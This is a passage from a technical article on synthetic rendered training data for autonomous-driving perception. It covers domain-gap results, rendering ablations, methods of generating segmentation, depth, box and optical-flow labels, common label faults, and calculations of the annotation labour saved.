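Wrenninge and Unger also ran the test in reverse, using networks trained on Cityscapes photographs to label the synthetic images. DeepLab scored 78.8 on real Cityscapes images, 63.6 on Synscapes, 45.8 on the game images and 23.9 on SYNTHIA. FRRN's scores were lower throughout but ranked in the same order. They take this as a sign, though not proof, that Synscapes has the smallest domain gap of the three synthetic datasets.

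Part of the difference seems to come from the game's test labels. On the game images, DeepLab scored zero or close to it for poles, trains and bicycles. So did a DeepLab network trained on game images, which suggests that the labels for these classes are missing or unusable. Without the three classes, the averages are 66.4 for Synscapes and 54.4 for the game, and the gap narrows from 18 points to 12.

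Because every scene parameter varied independently, Wrenninge and Unger could also check which ones correlated with low scores. Motion blur and the height of the sun had the strongest effect on the Cityscapes-trained network. Blur lowered scores most for poles, walls and fences, whose vertical edges it smears. Simulated cameras that stay sharp at speed therefore omit an effect that changes at least this network's performance.

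### Does realism pay?

Wrenninge and Unger see "strong evidence for the importance of realism" in their results. But the comparison with the game and SYNTHIA doesn't isolate the effect of realism. Synscapes imitates Cityscapes and includes all 19 classes scored in that benchmark, which gave it an advantage there. It also had a new scene in every image, while the other two datasets came from fixed worlds.

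Their own detection experiment shows how much the choice of test images matters. A detector trained on Synscapes scored an mAP of only 9.2 on KITTI, while one trained on KITTI scored 45.6. They attribute the gap to Synscapes having been designed around Cityscapes, and the rendering was no less realistic than before. (After fine-tuning on KITTI, the same detector reached 51.9, so the rendered images were still useful.) Similarly, Jadon and colleagues found that training on Synscapes gave better results on Cityscapes than training on RealDriveSim, but worse results on American streets.

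There is also a commercial interest. Both authors worked at 7D Labs, which was already selling products and services around synthetic data, according to Unger (2018). That source, *SynCity*, is a public report on the project behind the dataset. *SynCity* reports that realism played a key role in experiments that systematically varied the accuracy of the rendering, but it gives no scores, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

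Silva and colleagues ran experiments of that kind. They had the 3D files for UrbanSyn, a path-traced driving dataset of 7,539 images that several of them had helped create. They rendered the same scenes repeatedly, each time with one aspect changed, and trained DeepLab and SegFormer, a newer type of network, on each version. The table gives mean IoU averaged over three sets of real photographs: Cityscapes, the American BDD100K and the worldwide Mapillary Vistas.

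| Change to the rendering | DeepLab | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 52.4 |
| Simplified shapes | 44.4 | 51.5 |
| Random plain colours on surfaces | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| Grey noise patterns on surfaces | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| Approximate bounced light | 44.9 | 50.8 |
| One directional light instead of a sky | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| No haze | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Tone mapping by Drago's method | 44.3 | 53.7 |
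| Tone mapping by Reinhard's method | 40.5 | 49.1 |

When Silva and colleagues trained the unchanged version three times, scores typically varied by about 1.0 point for DeepLab and 0.6 for SegFormer, so differences of a point or less mean little.

The row for approximate bounced light is the study's closest comparison of path tracing with game-style lighting. For these images, the renderer followed only one or two bounces and estimated the rest. SegFormer lost 1.6 points and DeepLab lost almost nothing. More samples per pixel did not always help. DeepLab did well with only 32, SegFormer did best with 128, and both benefited from a mixture of grainy and cleaned-up images. Silva and colleagues suggest that some grain makes a network more robust to noise from real cameras.

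Surfaces mattered far more. When random plain colours replaced the realistic ones, SegFormer's score for traffic signs in Cityscapes fell from 68.7 to 22.6, while its score for cars fell only from 92.0 to 87.1. A sign without its printed face loses most of what distinguishes it. A game engine can show that face as well as a path tracer, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of accurate colours and textures than for that of accurate light.

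Simplifying shapes also had a surprisingly small effect. Silva and colleagues removed at least 95% of the polygons from vehicles and people, and the average score fell by less than a point. For these networks, poor geometry evidently doesn't spoil good lighting, at least on average, although Tsirikoglou and colleagues had argued that it would because the factors in realism multiply together. Individual classes can still suffer, as when SegFormer's score for trucks in Cityscapes dropped from 62.0 to 35.0.

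Haze added about three points to both networks' scores, even though only two of the four virtual districts had any. Tone mapping made a similar difference and takes almost no effort to change, but the best setting depends on the target dataset. Automatic exposure raised DeepLab's score on Cityscapes from 52.3 to 55.7 but lowered its score on BDD100K from 33.9 to 24.4. These results fit the judgment in *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark built from real traffic recordings, that differences in sensor data reduce a perception model's performance more than differences in the surroundings.

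*The Power of Light* isolates the effect of a single bounce of light, though with truck parts in a virtual factory. A white floor beneath the parts, outside the camera's view, reflected the ceiling lights onto them from below. In dim light, adding the floor raised a detector's mAP on real photographs from 55.8 to 60.9. In medium light the gain was 1.7 points, and in bright light the score fell by 1.0. Placing the parts in a complete virtual factory raised the bright-light score by a further 15.6 points, but it changed the background as well as the light, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate their effects.

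Appearance still matters. Cabon and colleagues gained 11 points of tracking accuracy just by rendering Virtual KITTI in a newer engine. Lu and colleagues restyled CARLA scenes and raised a detector's average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 from 35.1 to 40.6. Neither improvement required path tracing. On present evidence, a team with a limited budget should get the surface colours, haze and camera processing right before it spends money on simulating more bounces of light. That advice rests largely on one dataset and one task, segmentation.

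Other tasks may need even less realism. Nikolenko cites experiments suggesting that SYNTHIA and the game images were already realistic enough for object detection. *RAP* (2025) trained a driving planner, which chooses the car's path, partly on crude drawings with boxes for objects and a plain sky and ground. With the total number of training examples fixed, an equal mix of drawings and real images worked better than real images alone. A planner mainly needs the locations of objects, which boxes show well enough, whereas a segmentation network has to find exact edges, such as the edge of a sleeve.

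Rendering settings matter even less after fine-tuning on real images. When Silva and colleagues combined their best settings for SegFormer, its score on Cityscapes rose from 60.7 to 64.0 without any real training images. After fine-tuning on Cityscapes, the network that had started with the improved renders scored 81.2, and the one that had started with the ordinary renders scored 81.4. A network trained only on real images scored 78.5. On the other two sets of photographs, the improved renders kept a lead of less than a point. Silva and colleagues did not fine-tune the networks trained on randomly coloured surfaces, so it remains unknown whether real images can also make up for bad materials.

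## Producing the labels

A graphics program already has the information needed to label its images and only has to write it out in a form that a network can train on. Engineers who control the scene can do this directly, but researchers who took their images from a commercial game had to recover the information from outside the game.

### Object numbers in place of colours

To make the label image, the program draws the same view again without lights, textures or haze and paints each object in one flat colour that encodes its number. An ordinary image file stores red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a common rule is

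object number = R + 256 · G + 65,536 · B.

A pixel with R = 17, G = 2 and B = 0 belongs to object 17 + 512 + 0 = 529. The program looks up 529 in the scene's list and finds, for example, the nearer of two parked cars. The object numbers serve as the label for instance segmentation, and replacing each number with its object's class gives the label for semantic segmentation.

Tools pack the numbers differently. CARLA's *Instance segmentation sensor* describes a format with the class in the red channel and the object number in green and blue. In that format, the same pixel's red value of 17 would give the object's class, and the 2 and 0 in the other channels would identify the object. Decoding a file with the wrong rule produces wrong numbers without an error message, so it is worth checking one known object by hand.

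A renderer normally averages several samples per pixel to avoid jagged outlines, but in the label image this can produce the number of the wrong object. At an edge between objects 529 and 533, the average can be 531, which might be the number of the woman at the crossing. The program therefore takes a single sample per pixel for the label image and saves it in a lossless format.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one object. NVIDIA's *Annotators Information*, the manual for its labelling tools, describes two kinds of number image. One numbers each of a model's smallest parts separately, so a car's wheel and door can get different numbers. The other groups unlabelled parts with the labelled object they belong to, which is usually what a driving dataset needs.

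### Distances and boxes

A rasteriser already computes the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, so it only has to save the result. This distance can be measured from the camera itself or from its image plane. A point 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side is 22.4 metres from the camera but 20 metres from the image plane. NVIDIA offers both versions and writes a zero where a pixel shows no object. If a training program treated those zeros as distances, the network would learn that the sky is zero metres from the camera.

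To find where a point lands in the image, the program uses the geometry of a pinhole camera:

u = f · X / Z and v = f · Y / Z.

Here the point is X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead of the camera, and u and v are the corresponding horizontal and vertical distances in pixels from the image centre. The focal length f is also in pixels. An object of height H therefore appears f · H / Z pixels tall. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall covers 2,000 × 1.8 / 40 = 90 pixels at 40 metres and 36 pixels at 100 metres.

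The scene description already contains the position, size and heading that define a 3D box. To get a flat box from this, the program calculates the eight corners, converts them to the camera's coordinates and projects them onto the image. The smallest and largest values of u and v are the edges of the flat box. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, directly ahead with its rear bumper 20 metres away, the rear corners are 180 pixels apart and the front corners 147, so the flat box is 180 pixels wide.

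The formula also gives an answer for a car behind the camera, where Z is negative, so the program must remove such cars first. The example code in CARLA's *Bounding boxes* keeps only boxes in front of the vehicle and less than 50 metres away. An engineer who copied it unchanged would get no box for the pedestrian at 100 metres, although she is still 36 pixels tall.

Projection alone gives a box even to a car hidden behind a building. Searching the number image for every pixel marked 529 and taking the outermost ones gives a box around the visible part only. Gazebo's *Sensors*, the documentation of a robot simulator, calls these two kinds "full" and "visible" boxes, while NVIDIA calls them "loose" and "tight". If a van hides two thirds of a parked car's width, the car's two boxes have an IoU of 0.33, so a detector that draws one kind perfectly would fail a test that uses the other.

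Boxes also overlap in crowds. According to *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (Lyssenko, 2021), an earlier method used the region inside a pedestrian's box to determine how far away the pedestrian was. This worked for people standing alone, but in a group the box may contain somebody else. Lyssenko's method traces each pixel back to a position in the virtual world and finds the pedestrian there, so it matches each distance to the right person.

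### Motion

The label for optical flow is the difference between two projections of the same point. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a fixed point two metres to the side of the camera's path appears 2,000 × 2 / 20 = 200 pixels from the image centre when it is 20 metres ahead. After the car has driven one metre, the point appears at 2,000 × 2 / 19 = 210.5 pixels. The label is an arrow 10.5 pixels long, pointing away from the centre.

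If the object moves as well, the program has to follow the same spot on its surface. *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow* (2015) used a version of the free 3D program Blender modified to save, for each pixel, the 3D position of that spot at different moments. Subtracting the positions gives the movement in metres, and the camera's focal length converts it to pixels.

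In *Playing for Benchmarks*, Richter and colleagues computed the same thing from a chain of matrices (tables of numbers that move and rotate points):

s = C P V W x.

The matrix W places a point x of the object in the world, V converts it to the camera's view, and P and C turn it into an image position s. For each pixel, the program reverses these steps to find x, for instance a spot on a car's number plate. It then applies the next frame's matrices to x to find its new image position. Because people bend as they walk, the team also had to rerun the game code that deforms each figure.

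The direction of the motion arrows often causes confusion. NVIDIA counts movement to the left and upwards as positive, so a shift of 10.5 pixels to the right becomes −10.5. Some datasets store the motion from the current frame back to the previous one. Moving a single cube to the right and checking the sign settles both questions.

### Labelling a commercial game from outside

For *Playing for Data*, Richter and colleagues wanted images from Grand Theft Auto V but had no access to its source code or 3D models. But the game has to send its shapes and materials to the graphics card, so the team inserted software that imitated the graphics library and recorded all commands between the game and the card. During play, they saved every 40th frame along with the information needed to redraw it.

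Each drawing command combines a mesh (the triangles that form a shape), a texture (the image on its surface) and a shader (a small program that helps compute its appearance). These resources get new memory addresses whenever the game restarts. The team therefore identified each one by a hash, a 128-bit number calculated from its contents, so a car door kept the same identity in every session.

They then rendered each frame again with their own shader, which wrote the IDs of the mesh, texture and original shader into each pixel. Neighbouring pixels with the same three IDs formed a patch. A car usually consisted of several patches, but a patch almost never included two kinds of object, so the patch borders followed the outlines of objects and nobody had to trace them.

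An annotator chose a class and clicked on a patch. The software gave the same class to every patch with the same mesh, texture and shader in all the images. It also created 2,295 rules from regularities in the labels. If one mesh kept receiving the label "car", for example, the software applied that label wherever the mesh appeared, even with different paint. A sign too distant to recognise in one image could get its label from another image that showed it close up. Annotators had to open only the images in which more than 3% of the area was still unlabelled.

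The team labelled 98.3% of the area of 24,966 images in 49 hours, or about seven seconds per image. They estimate that the methods used for CamVid or Cityscapes would have required at least 12 person-years. This is reasonable, since CamVid, a set of British street images, took an hour per image, and 25,000 hours is 12.5 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The 49 hours do not include computer processing, which took about 30 seconds per frame, or roughly 200 hours in total.

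Richter and colleagues found that 26.5% of the combinations of mesh, texture and shader occur in only one image, and half occur in four or fewer. They cite this to show that the images don't all look alike, even though labels spread easily among them. But the count gives a small sign as much weight as a road surface, so it is weak evidence of how varied whole images are.

To see whether the images were useful, the team trained a segmentation network on batches of four real and four game images, then briefly fine-tuned it on real images alone. They tested it on 233 CamVid photographs with 11 classes. The full CamVid training set has 367 images.

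| Real images used | Game images used | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 65.0 |
| None | All | 43.6 |
| One quarter | All | 63.9 |
| One third | All | 65.2 |
| One half | All | 66.5 |
| All | All | 68.9 |

Training on a third of the real images plus the game images beat training on the full real set by only 0.2 points, which is better treated as a tie. Matching the full set's accuracy with two thirds less hand labelling is still a strong result. Adding the game images to the whole real set raised accuracy by 3.9 points, which is more convincing evidence that the network learned something new from them.

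On KITTI, with 100 training and 46 test images, adding the game data raised the mean IoU from 59.0 to 61.6. The gain came entirely from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0 to 29.7. The other ten classes together lost about a point, though cyclists alone fell from 27.9 to 22.6. The network seems to have learned almost nothing about pedestrians from the real training images and to have learned to recognize them from the game data instead.

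### From clicks to reusable labels

The patch method produced class labels but could not separate one car from the next. In *Playing for Benchmarks*, Richter and colleagues grouped parts into objects by checking which ones the game placed with the same matrix. The grouping also resolved conflicts over shared parts, such as wheels the game used on both buses and trucks, because the software could give each vehicle the class that most of its patches had. The new system could record at video rate, and the team collected 254,064 frames labelled with classes, 3D boxes and optical flow.

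People still had to label any surface that the camera had not shown before. Angus, ElBalkini and colleagues (2018), in *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset*, avoided this by labelling the surfaces in the game's files. They found 56,540 surfaces that mattered for road scenes and chose 3,388 viewpoints that together showed them all. Experts labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and animals, and paid online workers labelled the rest. The team then replaced every texture with a solid colour for its class, so they could record a drive once and render it twice, with normal textures for the picture and solid colours for the label.

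The online work took 426 hours. The team then rendered 1,355,568 images, and rendering more would not have added to the online work. Each surface received about seven votes, so one vote per surface would have taken about 60 hours, not much more than the 49 hours for *Playing for Data*.

Even with six or seven votes per surface, the workers agreed with experts on only about 75% of a sample of 200 surfaces. If they label a kerb as road, the error appears in every image of that kerb, so adding more images doesn't average it out. Annotators who trace each photograph separately make different mistakes in different photographs. An engineer could reduce such errors by asking experts to check the surfaces that cover the most pixels.

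Angus and colleagues trained a segmentation network on up to 220,000 of the images and tested it on Cityscapes, where it scored a mean IoU of 13.9, against 17.0 for a network trained on *Playing for Benchmarks* and 44.9 for one trained on real images. After fine-tuning on a quarter of the Cityscapes training images it scored 42.2, and after fine-tuning on all of them it matched the network trained on real images. The rendered images therefore replaced some real labels, but adding them to the full real set did not raise the score. A fine-tuned SegNet scored 38.8, below the 41.2 it reached with real images alone.

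In *Free supervision from video games* (2018), Krähenbühl instead computed the labels while the game was running. He added instructions to the game's shaders so that each frame produced its labels along with the picture. For optical flow, the modified shader calculated every point's position twice, once with the current frame's settings and once with the previous frame's. If another surface was more than 10 centimetres nearer to the camera at the earlier position, he marked the point as hidden.

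He found the classes by reading the names that programmers had left in the shaders, such as "tree". Sorting these names took roughly ten minutes per game but gave only seven classes: tree, vegetation, person, weapon, car, object and structure. Roads, pavements and buildings, which don't move, all fell under "structure", so the class labels are of little use for teaching a car where it may drive. Depth and motion do not depend on the class names. The method also worked unevenly across games. He recorded three, but could report object tracking and optical flow only for Grand Theft Auto V.

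The game's licence limits all of this work. Richter and colleagues note that the publisher allows non-commercial use of footage on conditions such as not revealing the plot, and Angus and colleagues cite the same policy. A company that sells vehicles could hardly rely on that policy. Permission to use footage also doesn't obviously cover changing the program, and Krähenbühl had to get past a signature check that blocks modified shaders. A company that builds its own streets avoids these problems, although it still needs suitable licences for any 3D models it buys.

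### Glass and reflections

Labels generated by rendering software can be wrong. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (2023) reports that Blender's built-in label images are incorrect for translucent surfaces, fog and anything blurred, because Blender produces them as by-products of rendering the picture. The paper instead calculates labels directly from the shapes in the scene.

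Even when the shapes are accurate, someone has to decide how to label glass. One pixel of a windscreen can show the glass, the driver behind it and a reflection of the sky, but a number image holds only one object per pixel. Game engines often draw transparent surfaces separately from solid ones, and Angus and colleagues report that *Playing for Benchmarks* left vehicle glass unlabelled for this reason. Cordts and colleagues told the Cityscapes annotators to treat windows as part of the car, so a driver behind glass counts as "car". A network trained on rendered labels that mark the same driver as a person would learn an answer that is scored as wrong on Cityscapes.

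Depth has the same ambiguity, since the glass and the driver are at different distances. *LayeredFlow* (2024) modified Blender's renderer to record an object, position and motion each time a ray passes from air into a surface, so a pixel can have several correct labels. To check whether an ordinary tool labels the glass or what is behind it, an engineer can place a figure behind a pane of glass in an empty scene and read the object number and distance at a pixel where the two overlap.

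Mirrors mainly spoil the motion labels. For example, if a shop window facing the car is 20 metres away and reflects a stationary cyclist 10 metres in front of it, the reflection looks like a cyclist 30 metres away. If the reflection appears two metres to the side, it shifts by 4.6 pixels as the car drives one metre closer, but the motion label gives the shift of glass two metres to the side, which is 10.5 pixels. The class label "building" is arguably right, because the car shouldn't brake for a reflection.

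An engineer can find such errors by moving the pixels of the second frame back along their motion labels and comparing the result with the first frame. A large difference in colour at a point that nothing has hidden suggests glass or a reflection. *Video Task Decathlon* (2023) describes a similar test, which checks predicted motion using the outlines of objects instead of their colours.

### Thin and nearly hidden objects

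To a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a cable two centimetres thick appears 0.4 pixels wide at 100 metres. In the rendered picture, each pixel along the cable mixes cable and sky. The label image has only one sample per pixel, which hits the cable about 40% of the time, so the cable is labelled as a row of dashes, with gaps that match nothing in the picture.

Small errors in the outline also affect thin objects most. Cordts and colleagues reduced the resolution of the correct Cityscapes labels by a factor of eight and scored them against the originals. The IoU was 98.6 for road and 96.2 for car, but only 69.5 for pole. One remedy is to render the number image at four times the width and height. The program can then count how many of the 16 small pixels in each normal pixel belong to each object, and exclude the normal pixel from training if no object has a clear majority.

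Nearly hidden people cause the opposite problem, because the label is correct but the image contains too little evidence for it. Suppose a pedestrian would cover 1,500 pixels in full view, but a parked van hides all but 30 pixels of one shoe. The program still labels her as a person and may give her a full-length box. A human annotator would probably not notice her, and Cityscapes has a class for areas that are too distant or hidden to identify. Training on many such examples makes the network more likely to report people on almost no evidence, and in a test, each such person it fails to report counts as a miss.

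The obvious check is to remove people whose visible share is below some threshold, but NVIDIA's software records how much of an object is hidden only if the object is a single mesh. Otherwise it writes −1, so a filter that discards everything above 0.9 would keep a hidden pedestrian whose coat is a separate mesh. The manual also contradicts itself by defining the value as visible pixels divided by total pixels while stating that 0 means fully visible.

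A safer method is to render the number image twice, once with the whole street and once with only the pedestrian, and compare her pixel counts. Here, 2% of her pixels are visible. The training program should ignore those pixels, because relabelling them as background would teach the network that a shoe is pavement. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit street passes this test even if no one could see her. For night scenes, an engineer can render the picture with and without the pedestrian and check that the difference is larger than the camera's noise.

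### Timing and software faults

A label can also come from a slightly different moment than its picture. *BEDLAM2.0* (2025), a dataset of rendered people, combines seven renders from successive moments into each picture to imitate motion blur, and takes the depth from the middle moment. Its developers found that their software, Unreal Engine, saved the camera position from the last moment instead, and wrote an extension to correct this.

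The shutter stayed open for a sixtieth of a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 10 centimetres between the middle and last renders. For a point two metres to the side, that movement would misplace the label by one pixel if the point were 20 metres ahead, but by 16 pixels if it were five metres ahead. Projecting the corner of a nearby kerb with the saved camera position would reveal the error, because the projected point would miss the corner in the picture.

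NVIDIA's *Changelog* lists several more faults that the company fixed in 2025. One could produce wrong class labels when the set of visible objects changed but their number stayed the same, as when a cyclist leaves the frame just as a pedestrian enters. Another omitted labels when objects completely covered the background. Looking at a few ordinary frames might not have exposed either fault. A team can guard against such faults with a small test scene whose correct labels it has worked out by hand, rerunning the test after every software update.

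### Different rules for the same street

Even an accurate label can follow the wrong dataset's rules. Cityscapes treats a cyclist as two objects, a rider and a bicycle, and so do the tracking labels of BDD100K, according to *Video Task Decathlon*. KITTI combines them in one class, "cyclist", and *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) still does this in its hand-labelled test videos.

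The difference affects boxes as well as names. Suppose a cyclist and bicycle together fill a box 100 pixels wide and 170 tall, and the rider alone fills a box 80 wide and 130 tall inside it. The IoU of the two boxes is 10,400 / 17,000 = 0.61. If the label covers both rider and bicycle but the detector boxes only the rider, the same detection would pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.7.

Other labelling rules are easier to overlook. Cordts and colleagues define a rider as someone who relies on a device to move, which includes people in wheelchairs and drivers of convertibles, but someone pushing a bicycle is labelled a person. Kerbs belong to the pavement in Cityscapes but form a separate class in URSA. To save work, Cityscapes annotators also labelled the gaps in objects such as fences as part of the object, whereas a renderer labels whatever is visible through each gap. A network that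 learned from rendered fences would therefore be marked wrong in those gaps when tested on Cityscapes.

It helps to label the smallest useful parts separately, such as rider, bicycle and kerb, and merge the labels later for each dataset. Merging takes one line in a table, but splitting a combined cyclist label requires the original scene. The merging rules need testing because in NVIDIA's tool a part inherits the labels of the object it belongs to, so a bicycle attached to a rider can be labelled as both. Before training, an engineer can test the rules by rendering one scene with a cyclist, a parked bicycle, someone pushing a bicycle, a wheelchair user and a driver behind glass, converting the labels, and comparing each result with the target dataset's written definitions.

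## Counting the annotation work removed and the work that remains

Rendered images save labour only if the hand labelling they replace takes longer than the work of producing them. Hand labelling can take from a few seconds for one box to more than three hours for labelling every pixel of a foggy street image by class, so the saving depends heavily on which labels a team needs.

### Labelling times by hand

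| Label | Dataset | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Box around one object | various | about 7 seconds |
| Coarse class map | Cityscapes | under 7 minutes |
| Fine class map | CamVid | 60 minutes (or 20) |
| Fine class map | BDD100K | 75 minutes |
| Fine class map | Cityscapes | over 90 minutes |
| Fine class map | Mapillary Vistas | 94 minutes |
| Fine class map, bad weather or darkness | ACDC | 3.3 hours |

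The Cityscapes times come from Cordts and colleagues, who produced both the coarse and the fine maps. For the coarse maps, annotators drew rough polygons that each stayed within a single class and together covered 67.5% of the pixels, compared with 97.1% for the fine maps. Most of the 90 minutes therefore went on the additional 30% or so of pixels, many of them along the edges of objects. Das, Xian and colleagues (2022), in *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation*, estimated the BDD100K time by labelling ten images themselves. Angus and colleagues cite 94 minutes per image for Mapillary Vistas, which Neuhold (2017) describes as 25,000 street images with 66 classes. At that rate, labelling the whole dataset would take nearly 20 person-years.

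Sources disagree on how long the CamVid images took to label. Richter and colleagues give 60 minutes per image, while *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time* (2020) gives about 230 hours for all 701 images, or just under 20 minutes each. By the survey's figure, labelling the *Playing for Data* images with CamVid's method would have taken about four person-years instead of 12.

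Boxes take far less time to draw. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, assume seven seconds per box, an estimate from 2013. At that rate, boxing the 19 or so people and vehicles in an average Cityscapes image would take a little over two minutes. The estimate may be slightly low for traffic. For *EMT* (2025), a set of 20 driving videos with about 570,000 boxes, professional annotators spent around 70 hours per video, or roughly nine seconds per box, even with software that carried the boxes from frame to frame.

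Bad weather more than doubles the work of making a fine class map. *ACDC*, by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, contains 4,006 street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and even a person can't make out parts of them. Annotators first labelled only the pixels they were sure of. They then used the video around the frame and a photograph of the same place in clear daylight to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. Checkers reviewed the labels after each stage. To get the clear photographs, the team drove every route again in good weather and matched the recordings by GPS. These precautions seem worthwhile, since BDD100K's annotators labelled night scenes the same way as day scenes, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider the resulting labels unreliable.

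A renderer labels a foggy street as quickly as a sunny one, so each rendered image can save the most labour in bad weather, when labelling by hand is slower. But fog and rain are hard to simulate, which may limit how many real images the rendered ones can replace.

### The jobs that rendering leaves

Someone has to model or buy the objects, write the scene rules, and assign every model a class. Assigning classes to moving objects is quick. Angus and colleagues had experts label around 500 vehicle, 900 pedestrian and 30 animal models from Grand Theft Auto V, and finding all the relevant pedestrians and animals took one person at most three hours. Labeling the roads, buildings and other fixed surfaces took 426 hours. The team says this was about 22% of the annotation time for *Playing for Benchmarks*, which implies roughly 1,900 hours for that dataset. None of these figures include building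 the city, the largest item, because the game's publisher had already paid for it.

Computing costs little by comparison. Two PCs rendered and labelled all 1.36 million of Angus and colleagues' images in about 63 hours. Path tracing is much slower. At the rate in *The Power of Light*, 25,000 high-quality images would take 43 days, but this would still cost under $1,000 at the $0.93 an hour that Griffin and colleagues give for renting a data-centre graphics card. The actual cost depends on the scene and the machine, but it would have to be many times higher to match the cost of the 3D content.

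Real photographs used for testing still need careful labels, and labelling them is a large share of the work. Of the 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images, 2,975 are for training and 2,025 are for validation and testing. Even perfect rendered training images would have removed only 60% of the fine labelling, leaving about 3,000 hours. In ACDC, which has an unusually large test set, they would have removed 40% and left over 7,900 hours. A team that fine-tunes its model on real images has to label those as well.

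### Break-even at equal accuracy

To measure the annotation work saved, it makes more sense to count the hand-labelled images a team can leave out without losing accuracy than to multiply the number of rendered images by the time a person would need to label each one. By the second method, Angus and colleagues saved two million hours, or about 1,000 working years. But no one would have labelled 1.36 million frames by hand, and adding rendered images to the full Cityscapes training set did not raise their network's score.

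The game images in *Playing for Data* took 49 hours to label and replaced about two thirds of CamVid's 367 training images at equal accuracy. At an hour each, the 245 or so CamVid images they replaced would have taken 245 hours to label, so the game saved about 196 hours, a fivefold reduction. Comparing the time per image instead gives a factor of about 500. If CamVid images took only 20 minutes each, the saving falls to around 30 hours, and writing the software that recorded the game could easily have taken longer than that.

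The general formula is

saving = N · t − C,

where N is the number of hand-labelled images that the rendered ones replace at equal accuracy, t is the labelling time per image, and C is the time spent on 3D content, scene rules, class mapping and checks. A team can find N by training on its rendered images plus different numbers of real ones, since the benefit depends on the mixture.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 3,000 finely labelled training images, each taking 1.5 hours to label, and that rendered images can replace 2,000 of them. The rendered images save 3,000 hours of labelling, while the other 1,000 images still take 1,500 hours. The team saves 1,000 hours overall if the content work takes 2,000 hours, but loses 1,500 if it takes 4,500. The break-even point is 3,000 hours if everyone's time costs the same. If an hour of a 3D artist's time costs as much as three hours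 of an annotator's, the content work has to take less than 1,000 hours to save money.

Reuse can change the result completely. Say that 4,000 of the 4,500 hours go into a virtual city that later projects can share, and each project needs another 500 hours to adapt the cameras, classes and scene rules. The saving over k projects is then

k · (3,000 − 500) − 4,000 hours.

Using rendered images in one project adds a net 1,500 hours of work, but using them in two saves a total of 1,000 hours, and using them in five saves 8,500. The table gives the same calculation for other types of label, again with rendered images replacing 2,000 real ones in each project. The figures for bounding boxes are based on 19 objects per image.

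| Label replaced | Labelling saved per project | Net saving, one project | Net saving, five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine class maps, bad weather | 6,600 h | 2,100 h | 26,500 h |
| Fine class maps | 3,000 h | −1,500 h | 8,500 h |
| Coarse class maps | 230 h | −4,270 h | −5,350 h |
| Boxes | 70 h | −4,430 h | −6,150 h |

For coarse maps and boxes, each project adds to the time lost, because adapting the virtual city takes longer than labelling the photographs. A team that needs only boxes around visible cars therefore has little reason to build a virtual city to save labour, though it may want one for other reasons, such as adding rare situations to its training data.

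### Coarse, fine and rendered labels in one budget

Teams can also combine cheap labels with rendered ones. Das and colleagues trained a network on coarse label maps of real photographs, to teach it how real streets look, and on rendered Synscapes images, to teach it where objects end. They added a penalty for misplaced edges on the rendered images and pasted rendered objects into the photographs. The network then filled the gaps in the coarse maps, labelling a pixel only if it gave the same answer for six flipped or resized versions of the image, with an average confidence above 0.9. They then trained the network again on the completed maps, and repeated the filling and retraining as needed.

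With 8,000 coarse maps, which represent 933 hours of labelling, the network reached a mean IoU of 77.5 on Cityscapes. The same type of network scored 77.4 after ordinary training on all 2,975 fine maps, which represent 4,462 hours. The advantage was even larger when labelling time was short. The combined method scored 67.5 with 58 hours of coarse labelling, while 75 hours of fine labelling gave only 37.2, probably in part because 75 hours is enough to label just 50 images. On BDD100K, 466 hours of coarse labels gave 58.5 and 3,750 hours of fine labels gave 58.8, though Das and colleagues simulated the coarse maps for that dataset.

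The averages on Cityscapes are equal, but the results for some classes differ. The combined method did better on trains (85.6 to 80.6) and riders (64.7 to 60.6) but worse on pavements (78.2 to 84.5). If a driving system needs to find the edge of the pavement precisely, the labels that take less work to produce are not an equal substitute.

Das and colleagues count the rendered images as free. This is fair for a team that can download Synscapes, but a team that had to build a similar dataset would initially have only the 3,529 hours saved on labelling to offset the work. The rendered images also account for only part of the result, because the repeated filling of gaps contributed too. Removing the penalty for misplaced edges, which the researchers applied only to rendered images, lowered the score by between 1.9 and 3.1 points at the three smallest budgets.

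Fine labels still helped when there was money for them. Fine-tuning the combined method's network on all the fine maps raised its score to 81.8, compared with 79.3 for a network first trained on coarse maps alone.

### Models that label real photographs

Foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on huge collections of mostly real images, are now an alternative to rendering. Many can find objects from a text prompt such as "bus". They are too slow for a car's computer, but they can label recordings in a data centre to train a smaller detector. That detector learns from real images, which avoids the gap between rendered and real ones.

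Griffin and colleagues labelled four datasets this way, containing 3.4 million objects in total. The work took 1.27 hours on one graphics card and cost $1.18. They estimate that people would have needed 6,703 hours at seven seconds per box, and that an annotation service charging 3.6 cents per box would have cost $124,092. The model took about 1/5,000 of the time people would have needed and cost about 1/100,000 as much as the service.

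As with rendered images, the comparison is fair only if accuracy is equal, and on driving images it was far from equal. A small detector trained on automatic labels of ordinary web photographs had an mAP of 71.5, close to the 75.6 it had with human labels. On the driving images of BDD100K, its mAP was 29.8 with the best automatic labels and 43.4 with human labels. With automatic labels, it missed almost all riders and motorcycles, scoring at most 4.4 on each, compared with more than 31 with human labels. Most of the researchers work for Voxel51, a company that sells software for managing image datasets, but they report these failures and advise developers of driving systems to weigh the savings against the lost accuracy.

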